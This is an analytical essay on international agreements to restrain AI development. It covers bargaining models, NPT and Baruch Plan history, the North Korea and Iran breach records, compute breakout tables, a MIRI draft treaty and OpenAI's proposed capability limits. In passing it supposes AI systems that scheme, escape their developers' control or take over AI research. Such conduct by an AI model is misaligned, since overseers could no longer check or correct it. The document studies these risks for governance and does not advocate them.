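Stafford and Trager also ask whether the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Payment and sharing each work in some cases where the other fails.

Paying the laggard not to race fails because the leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard learns nothing. As the gap grows, the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens, and the most the leader is willing to pay falls. If the laggard would give up once it fell far enough behind, the leader can eventually stop paying without consequences. The laggard expects this and starts racing before the gap gets that wide. The leader expects that in turn and stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so neither state agrees to the deal. A single large payment also fails, since the laggard can take the money and race.

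Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard keeps up with the leader. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can still compete, which gives the leader a reason to continue. The difference between sharing knowledge and making payments matters most when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the decisive one is probably far off, because the laggard can then predict with some confidence when payments would stop.

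In a footnote, Stafford and Trager mention that the laggard could instead be compensated with use of the technology, for example through an online service, without being shown how it works. They do not analyse this option, but it is the supervised access that looked safest for keeping dangerous capability out of the laggard's hands. Like a payment, it would do little to help the laggard build general AI. The laggard would get medical advice and better electricity grids, but after ten years it would depend on the supplier and have no credible threat to race. The supplier could then reduce the service or attach new conditions. It could also turn a model off quickly, as Anthropic's customers learned in June 2026.

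A verified controller that the recipient runs itself, such as a program that balances a power grid, is only slightly better. The recipient can keep using it after a dispute, but won't learn from it how to train a frontier model.

Premises 1 and 4 are therefore in tension, because the benefits that are safest to hand over do least to make the supplier keep its promises. The recipient could preserve its threat in other ways, such as by keeping its own chips, researchers and existing models, as states would under MIRI's draft treaty. The roughly 40 countries that could make nuclear weapons have a similar latent ability, which gave suppliers a reason to keep their customers content. It also means that an agreement could break down quickly, and an AI agreement that deliberately preserved such an ability would accept the same risk.

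### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Davidad's argument for verified AI does not depend on threats. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, he suggested that a valuable safe route could change the race from one kind of game into another.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. The stag hunt takes its name from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag if he trusts the other to stay, but goes after the hare if he doubts it. The invented payoffs below show how an AI race could be either game.

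| What the two governments do | Own payoff in a prisoner's dilemma | Own payoff in a stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 5 |
| Own government races, rival restrains | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Own government restrains, rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whether the rival shows restraint (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). If verified AI raises the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged, a government that expects its rival to show restraint will want to do the same. Racing remains the best reply to a rival that races, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

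Which of them happens depends on trust. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is the better choice if

5p > 4p + (1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 0.5. If verified AI raised the value of joint restraint only to 4.5, the government would need to be more than two-thirds sure. A more valuable offer therefore makes up for weaker inspection, and better inspection makes up for a less valuable offer.

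Dalrymple's claim depended on there being a safe way to get much of the economic benefit, and on each party being able to know whether the others were following the same path. He thought proofs help with the second condition, since a checked proof gives people confidence in a system whose good behaviour would otherwise be hard to tell from scheming. Fully meeting that condition also requires finding hidden projects.

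He gave the example that people would not give up an option offering growth of 10 per cent a year if the alternative were nothing. But if they could have special-purpose systems covering 15 per cent of the economy, they might accept giving up the rest.

The weak point is the 4 in the second row, the payoff from racing alone. In Stafford and Trager's example, the winner gains 19 and the loser forfeits 76, so a safe alternative could hardly compete. A government that believes victory is that decisive is in a prisoner's dilemma, and the offer of a better grid controller will not change that. A government that expects unverified agents to escape anyone's control, including its own, might put the payoff from racing alone below 3, and would then prefer joint restraint even without an offer of verified AI. The offer matters most to governments between these two, which expect to gain from racing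 but also fear it.

Hatz also reports that, in a related model, some technical safety work may encourage states to deploy immature systems sooner. In that model, from *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard holds back from risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If a supplier's help with safety made general agents feel safe enough to use, it could hasten the deployment that the bargain is meant to prevent.

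### How long restraint would remain worthwhile

Dalrymple told the podcast that a successful programme would make it an equilibrium to hold off from full superintelligence for about 12 years. The estimate assumes that governments discount the future as investors do, at about 5 per cent a year. At that rate, benefits worth 100 if they start today are worth about 56 if they start in 12 years. At 2 per cent they are worth about 79, so a more patient government would lose less by waiting. Dalrymple thought such a government might wait much longer.

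Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gets a much shorter period from a model of a pause between two countries, in which the follower advances through its own research and what it picks up from the leader. Cooperation holds as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so each year a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts through month 18.9. Safety research that both sides match and verify extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8.

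The exact number of months depends on what Gan assumes about the leader's advantage, so it should not be read as a forecast. The direction of the result is more dependable because it follows from the growth of computing power. Dalrymple's 12 years estimates how long governments would want to wait if they could trust each other, whereas Gan's 19 months estimates how long they could afford the monitoring that trust requires. An agreement would last for the shorter period unless members kept strengthening the monitoring.

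Diffusion also has a more encouraging effect for the leader. When the leader pauses, the follower has less to copy and slows down as the gap closes, so the leader stays ahead for longer than its lead alone would suggest. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models whose answers they could train on (distillation) and worse algorithms to steal. This helps only against a rival that depends on copying.

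### What the nuclear powers promised in return

Under Stafford and Trager's deal, only the laggard gives anything up. The leader continues its research and reaches transformative AI about as soon as it would have in a race. The deal reduces accidents during development and decides who wins, but it does not stop anyone from building the decisive system. The model also leaves out any danger from the system itself, apart from its effect on the loser. It therefore offers some support to a supplier that wants to keep general agents for itself, but much less to someone who wants restraint because those agents might escape control.

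Stafford and Trager say in a footnote that their model leaves out limits on how states use the advanced technology, although the NPT contains one, the disarmament promise in Article VI.

The history of the negotiations suggests that states without nuclear weapons needed something in return for accepting unequal terms. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the core of a treaty that would ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to states without them. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between countries that had nuclear weapons and countries that did not. From the second half of 1967, Washington and Moscow revised the text, adding the provisions on sharing civilian technology and on disarmament. The UN General Assembly approved the revised treaty in June 1968.

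Dane Swango, a historian whom Stafford and Trager cite, denies that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. He notes that in 1968 the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty. But he also writes that non-aligned countries, and even the superpowers' allies, argued that they could not join a discriminatory system unless they got something in exchange.

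The non-nuclear states have been less successful in getting the disarmament they were promised. The United States and the Soviet Union did reduce their arsenals. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which they signed in 1991 as roughly equal rivals, each cut its deployed warheads to about 6,000. The remaining arsenals are still far larger than anyone else's. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States declared in Shenzhen that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported this alongside the argument that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much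 smaller. The Nonproliferation Treaty has been in force for 56 years, and the nuclear powers still disagree about who should take part in negotiations.

Non-nuclear states could wait for disarmament because the five nuclear powers already had the bomb and many of the other states had allies to protect them. A government that is behind in AI would be waiting while its rival approached a capability that the waiting government believes will decide the contest. A promise to negotiate later, with no deadline, is worth much less to that government than it was to Mexico or Sweden in 1968. A bargain modelled closely on the NPT might attract states with no prospect of building frontier AI, but China would have good reason to refuse it.

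### Why the Baruch Plan failed

A deal that also bound the leaders would answer this objection. Its precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the American financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered to hand its nuclear plants and eventually its weapons to an international authority.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, study the years from 1944 to 1951, when scientists and officials first asked whether countries could share the benefits of atomic energy without an arms race. According to Hatz, they describe the period just after the war as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding such a race and influential people considered giving up a monopoly. The shock of the bomb led people to take seriously proposals that would normally have looked naive.

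The Baruch Plan depended on an order of steps that Moscow would not accept. Baruch wanted inspection and international ownership in place first, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system worked. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted a convention to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first, with controls to follow. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped its own bomb project while the Americans still had weapons and the knowledge to make more. The Americans would have had to give up their weapons under the Soviet order with no assurance that anyone else was complying.

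Hatz's summary of Zaidi and Dafoe also lists growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and political manoeuvring inside the United States as problems. Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy did particular harm, because it made careful deliberation harder and undermined trust between governments. In Stafford and Trager's model, the Soviet Union, which had its own bomb by 1949, would count as a laggard close enough to the leader to prefer racing.

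An AI agreement that bound the leaders would have an advantage over the plan of 1946, because a halt to training can start everywhere on the same day. MIRI's draft, for example, gives all members the same 120 days to register their chips. Nobody would have to destroy weapons while a rival kept its own. But a simultaneous halt would also preserve the leader's advantage, since the leader would keep its existing models and its engineers would remember how to build better ones. A laggard could fairly suspect that the treaty was protecting someone else's lead. Verified AI could be part of the compensation. The laggard would presumably also ask for a share in controlling the general models used to make the verified systems, much as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants intended shared control of the dangerous half of the nuclear industry.

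The leader would have to give up an advantage that the laggard only hopes to gain. In the Baruch Plan, the US government offered to do that, though on its own terms and schedule. No US government has made such an offer for AI.

### Where the two leading governments stood in November 2026

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Donald Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence, but also said "we have to watch it". ("SI", for super intelligence, is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) In Washington on 20 November, he said that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, but added that "whoever wins SI wins". The remark about working together could fit a stag hunt, but the one about winning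 describes a prisoner's dilemma.

Trump also said he would keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, though he might sell it older ones. He acknowledged that China would develop its own if the United States refused to supply them. Four days earlier, on 16 November, the Commerce Department had issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Remote access would let a laggard benefit from AI hardware without possessing it. Chinese ministries objected to the rules, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told the newspaper that Washington seems to want joint management of the risks while keeping its technological advantage, which is a fair description of the NPT's approach from the laggard's side.

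The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both sides announced a standing dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other of incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by November" and called the subject super intelligence, while China's State Council promised it "in November" and called the subject AI.

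Before the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* summarised his aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct line for serious incidents. The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for both countries to guard jointly against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

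An oral understanding about military decisions is useful, but it does not cover the development of general agents. The incident channel resembles the crisis telephone lines between nuclear rivals, which reduce the chance of war by mistake but leave both arsenals unchanged. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the disputes over chips and export controls will still be open. AI diplomacy has developed within trade negotiations whose truce expires on 10 January 2027, so it may also depend on tariffs.

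### A limit proposed by the laboratories

The proposal closest to restraint in late 2026 came from a company, OpenAI. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers commit to common limits on how capable their models may become. Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone, agreed in advance, for how well they could understand and monitor AI behaviour. He warned that as soon as 2027 AI could speed up its own development and outpace people's ability to monitor it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Pachocki had not specified the first limit or when it might take effect.

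The proposal is conditional, like the if-then commitments discussed earlier. Developers would have to show that they can check a system before building a stronger one, which is close to the idea behind verified AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This milestone is a much lower standard than a mathematical proof.

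Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, the word or piece of a word that it processes as one unit. For a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each actual token)

A lower number means better prediction. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities as models enter the range of about 0.68 to 0.7. Such a number would be an attractive AI equivalent of an enrichment percentage because it tracks what a model can do rather than how many chips trained it, so it would not become outdated as training became more efficient.

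Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Two models might predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, with the logarithms of their probabilities adding up to −1,050 in both cases. If one company cuts the passage into 1,400 tokens and the other into 1,600, their log-perplexities would be 0.75 and 0.66, and a limit of 0.7 would stop only the second company. Dividing by the number of words instead would give 1.05 for both. The companies would also have to test on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training. These problems are solvable, and Pachocki did write that the limits should use other measurements too, but rivals would have to agree on many such details before they could check each other.

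Nothing yet compels a company to comply. Altman connected the idea to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Trump called the accord "morally binding", not legally enforceable. Congress might add firmer requirements after the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections, though Trump has opposed broad restrictions.

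All six companies are American, so a limit on them alone would restrain the leading country but not the one trying to catch up, the reverse of the NPT. If Gan and Lifland and colleagues are right about diffusion, Chinese developers would close the gap more slowly than the American companies fear, because they would have less to copy. But they would still close it, and as they got closer, the American companies would have more reason to abandon the limit unless Beijing had accepted one too.

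## Detecting and surviving a breach

If American and Chinese developers accepted a common limit, one of them or a developer in a third country might still cross it in secret. Premise 5 is that other states would catch such a breach in time to act. Governments have faced suspected breaches of the NPT since the early 1990s, and they have usually acted much more slowly than the inspectors who warned them.

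### What follows an inspector's doubts

IAEA inspectors report to the agency's board of governors, which has 35 member states. If the board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it "shall report" this to the UN Security Council and the General Assembly, according to the agency's statute. *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), an opinion article from ABP Live, explains that the board has some freedom over what to call non-compliance and when to report it. The Security Council may then impose sanctions, which takes nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The five permanent members are the five states that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons.

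The accused state can also leave the treaty under Article X by giving three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. The Council can use those months to respond, but the treaty does not require it to act. The standard safeguards agreement applies only while a state belongs to the NPT, so inspectors lose their right of access once the withdrawal takes effect.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

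North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit IAEA inspectors until 1992. It declared that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected hidden nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

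The board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and referred it to the Security Council the same day. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider, without imposing sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. A year later American officials considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but they feared starting a war in which South Korea would suffer enormous losses. Instead they negotiated the Agreed Framework of 1994, which froze the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

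The freeze ended in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. The other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid.

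The board referred the case to the Security Council again in February 2003, and the Council again imposed no sanctions. North Korea said it had reprocessed 8,000 spent fuel rods by the middle of that year. In February 2005 it announced that it had nuclear weapons, and on 9 October 2006 it tested one. Five days later, the Council imposed its first sanctions on the nuclear programme.

Inspectors noticed the problem 14 years before North Korea's test, so the detection half of premise 5 held. Other governments had three years and nine months between the country's withdrawal from the treaty and the test, but did not prevent it. More warning would probably not have helped, because those governments considered the available ways of stopping North Korea too dangerous.

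### Iran, 2002 to 2026

An Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, but Iran kept enriching uranium. In 2010 a cyberweapon called Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli project, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, but Iran replaced them.

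Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent in return for relief from sanctions. American officials calculated that the limits would keep it at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran then exceeded the limits step by step and began enriching to 60 per cent in 2021.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026). The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so Iran had enough for about ten. NTI calculates that a plant must remove 992 of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium to reach weapons grade, and that it has removed 988 by the time it reaches 60 per cent. American intelligence estimated that Iran could enrich enough for its first bomb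 in less than a week. The IAEA nevertheless said it had no credible evidence of a coordinated weapons programme.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Both attacked before the board had reported Iran to the Security Council. The board postponed that step three times and took it on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China, which can veto any new sanctions, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

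The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran let any one of its remaining members restore the old UN sanctions within 30 days, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refuse to recognise them.

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and Iran is not known to have enriched uranium since. But the inspectors also lost most of their knowledge of the programme as a result. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said on 18 November 2026 that the agency had lost track of the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent about 18 months earlier, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Slightly more than 200 kilograms may be in tunnels at Isfahan. Bloomberg, citing an IAEA document, reported that the risk of a secret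 Iranian weapon had risen since the second campaign began in February, according to Antena 3's *Iranul plănuiește retragerea din tratatul care interzice producerea de noi arme nucleare* (2026). In August the Israeli news site ynet quoted experts who thought Iran could still build a bomb in less than a year.

Iran has told the IAEA that inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens to attack it, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Members of parliament have registered bills on withdrawing from the NPT and are waiting for the state to decide, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Support for leaving the treaty has spread beyond parliament to the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, which asked the authorities on 12 November to study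 withdrawal, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

Some Iranian politicians oppose withdrawing from the treaty. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, quotes Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, who warned that leaving would suggest Iran was moving towards a bomb and help other countries act against it. In this sense the treaty still restrains Iran, because withdrawing would itself alert other countries.

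### Response times and breakout times

| Stage | North Korea | Iran, first referral | Iran, second referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubts to finding of a breach | Under 1 year (1992–93) | 3 years (2002–05) | 7 years (2018–25) |
| Finding to referral | Same day | 5 months | 15 months |
| Referral to UN sanctions | 13 years | 10 months | None from this referral by November 2026 |

A country with Iran's stockpile could have made enough material for its first bomb in less time than almost any of these stages took, though it would have needed more time to turn that material into a weapon. The system worked as well as it did because Iran waited, staying a short step from weapons-grade uranium for about four years. It may have feared the attack that eventually came, or being close to a bomb may have given it enough leverage.

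The breakout time for AI depends on how many chips a state has and how much computation the dangerous system needs. The table uses the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100 chip.

| Chips | Run of 10^25 operations | Run of 10^26 operations | Run of 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 117 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 12 days | 117 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |

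Nobody knows which column of the AI table, if any, leads to superintelligence. Inspectors know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, so they can tell when a state is getting close to having one. The AI table gives times but no such threshold.

The procedure in the MIRI draft is designed to be much faster than the nuclear one. A government accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer is unsatisfactory and the executive council agrees to an inspection, the government must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could arrive after about six days if the council decided at once. In that time, a country with 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 operations or get halfway through one of 10^26.

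Monitors stationed at a declared data centre might notice a forbidden run within hours, which would leave more time to respond. Destroying the chips would leave far more, since Scher and colleagues estimate that a country without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to build what it needed. They decided against destroying chips so that people could keep using existing AI. They rely instead on strong monitoring and on governments being willing to enforce the rules, though North Korea is a reason to doubt that willingness.

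### How many breaches each system could survive

Four countries acquired nuclear weapons after the NPT came into force in 1970: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is about one every 14 years. Only North Korea was a party to the treaty when it began its programme, so the figure describes the whole nonproliferation system rather than the behaviour of members. The system survived each case. Other countries did not rush to follow, and the prospect of retaliation has so far deterred the new nuclear states from using their weapons.

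Suppose an AI agreement had breaches at the same rate, but a single breach was fatal. If q is the chance of a breach in any one year, then

chance of surviving n years = (1 − q)^n

If q, the yearly chance of a breach, is 1 in 14, the agreement has a 48 per cent chance of lasting 10 years and a 23 per cent chance of lasting 20. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, it would need to cut q to about 0.5 per cent, roughly one-fourteenth of the nuclear rate. The chance of an AI breach could be higher or lower than the nuclear rate, which is based on only four cases from a different technology. But if MIRI is right about the stakes, the nuclear system's success rate, though rightly admired, would be far too low for an AI agreement.

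### Whether one breach would be decisive

MIRI's researchers consider the danger from one superintelligence comparable to that of a large-scale nuclear war. They think nobody knows how to make such a system share human goals, so it would be dangerous no matter who built it or why. Scher and colleagues see danger even if someone did manage to control it, because they expect that person or company to gain unrivalled economic and military power.

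The claim is partly true by definition. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of MIRI's text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so one such system would be enough. The disagreement is about whether a state that broke the agreement would get one.

Most breaches would not produce a superintelligence, since none of the many models already trained above the draft's limit was one. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. This leaves a wide safety margin, so a state that crossed the limit once could still be far from a superintelligence, much as a state that enriched uranium to 25 per cent would not yet have a bomb.

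If Horowitz and Kahn are right that AI's value rises by degrees, rivals could reduce or match the military or commercial advantage a state gained by secretly training a better model, and an AI agreement could survive more breaches than the NPT has. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, where they argue that possession matters far more, and cite the 2025 strikes on Natanz and Fordow as evidence. But Iran had no bomb at the time. Two governments went to war because it had come close to having one, which suggests that the strategic value of nuclear technology also rises by degrees.

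The importance of Horowitz and Kahn's exception for superintelligence depends largely on whether AI can take over AI research. If it can, Scher and colleagues expect that it could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. A small secret lead would then grow before others could respond, even if capability rose gradually. If human researchers, experiments or chip supplies still limited progress, rivals would have time to catch up, and one breach would be serious but not decisive. Nobody has observed the full process, so governments have to decide how to enforce an agreement without knowing which outcome to expect.

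### Protective actions

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows any member to take "protective actions" when it has credible evidence that someone is building a superintelligence, or is about to. The target may be a state outside the agreement. Except in an emergency, members should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they may sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. They must publicly name their targets and the conditions for stopping, and may not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. The executive council reviews each action afterwards.

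Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement could leave such threats unspoken, as other agreements do. They prefer to state them because a government is less likely to test the rules if it knows the consequences, and because written limits make abuse easier to identify.

Acting without the council's prior approval avoids the veto that has stalled the Security Council over Iran. But it also lets each member judge its own evidence, and that evidence may be wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had. The danger of such mistakes grows with the stakes. Let p be the probability that a suspected project is real and would succeed, L the harm it would do, and C the harm from attacking it. If an attack would certainly work, a government that weighs only these costs would attack when

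p × L > C

If the project would do 10 times as much harm as the attack, the government would attack when it was more than 10 per cent sure. If the project would do 1,000 times as much harm, the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent. A government that fully accepted MIRI's view of superintelligence could therefore justify bombing many harmless data centres, despite the draft's rule that force must be a last resort.

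Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran as a precedent. The strikes set back enrichment, but afterwards inspectors could no longer account for the stockpile, and more Iranian officials wanted to leave the treaty. Bombing data centres could have the same effect, since the surviving researchers and copied weights would be even harder to find than a few hundred kilograms of uranium. Force would also be more dangerous against the countries most able to build superintelligence. Under the draft, members should not retaliate against a justified attack, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither could bomb the other's laboratories and rely on it not to retaliate.

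### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. It argues that a state racing for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because they could not tolerate its success. The rivals might start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centre. If every leading state expects this, none has much to gain from racing.

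If a government could threaten its rival's data centres, a deal would depend less on trusting the rival's promises. The threat would also protect a state too far behind in AI to threaten to race, provided that state had good enough spies and hackers.

Rivals have to be able to see a project and damage it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, write that laboratories would need security good enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing their models, but weak enough for rival governments to observe and sabotage their work. They think both conditions probably hold while frontier training requires many thousands of chips. More efficient training could change that, since a project that needed only a few hundred chips would be easy to hide and move. They also rate the risk of war as high. Barnett and Scher work for MIRI and prefer an agreed halt, so their ratings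 favour their own proposal, but the visibility problem exists regardless of which proposal they prefer.

Gradual progress also makes it hard to decide when to respond. A slightly better model doesn't make it clear to everyone that a country has crossed a line, as a nuclear test does. A state could advance in steps that were each too small to justify an attack, and its rivals might act too late or attack over something harmless. An agreed limit would help even governments that relied mainly on sabotage, because they would know which step to respond to.

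### What a departing state would keep

The NPT does not require a state that leaves to return the nuclear technology it received as a member. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged suppliers to reserve the right to take back material and equipment if a customer withdrew or broke its safeguards agreement. In practice, suppliers can most easily cut off fuel. Iran's power plant at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, according to JNS, and without new deliveries it would eventually have to shut down. Inspectors can also seal a reactor, but a government can expel them and break the seals, as North Korea did.

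MIRI's version on the book's website is stricter than Article X. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large groups of chips and its chip-making machines or let inspectors disable them. It would remain subject to protective actions after leaving. These conditions address the right danger, since a state that kept 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations less than two weeks after the inspectors left. But a government leaving to build superintelligence would have no reason to give up its chips, so this requirement would work only if other states were prepared to take or destroy them.

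Chips have a physical location, but no supplier can make a former member delete a file. A verified controller for an electricity grid would keep running after the member left, though it would gradually lose its value as the grid changed and the certificate no longer matched it. The supplier would lose its leverage, but the controller would not be dangerous. The weights of a general model could be, because the departing state could train them further without limit.
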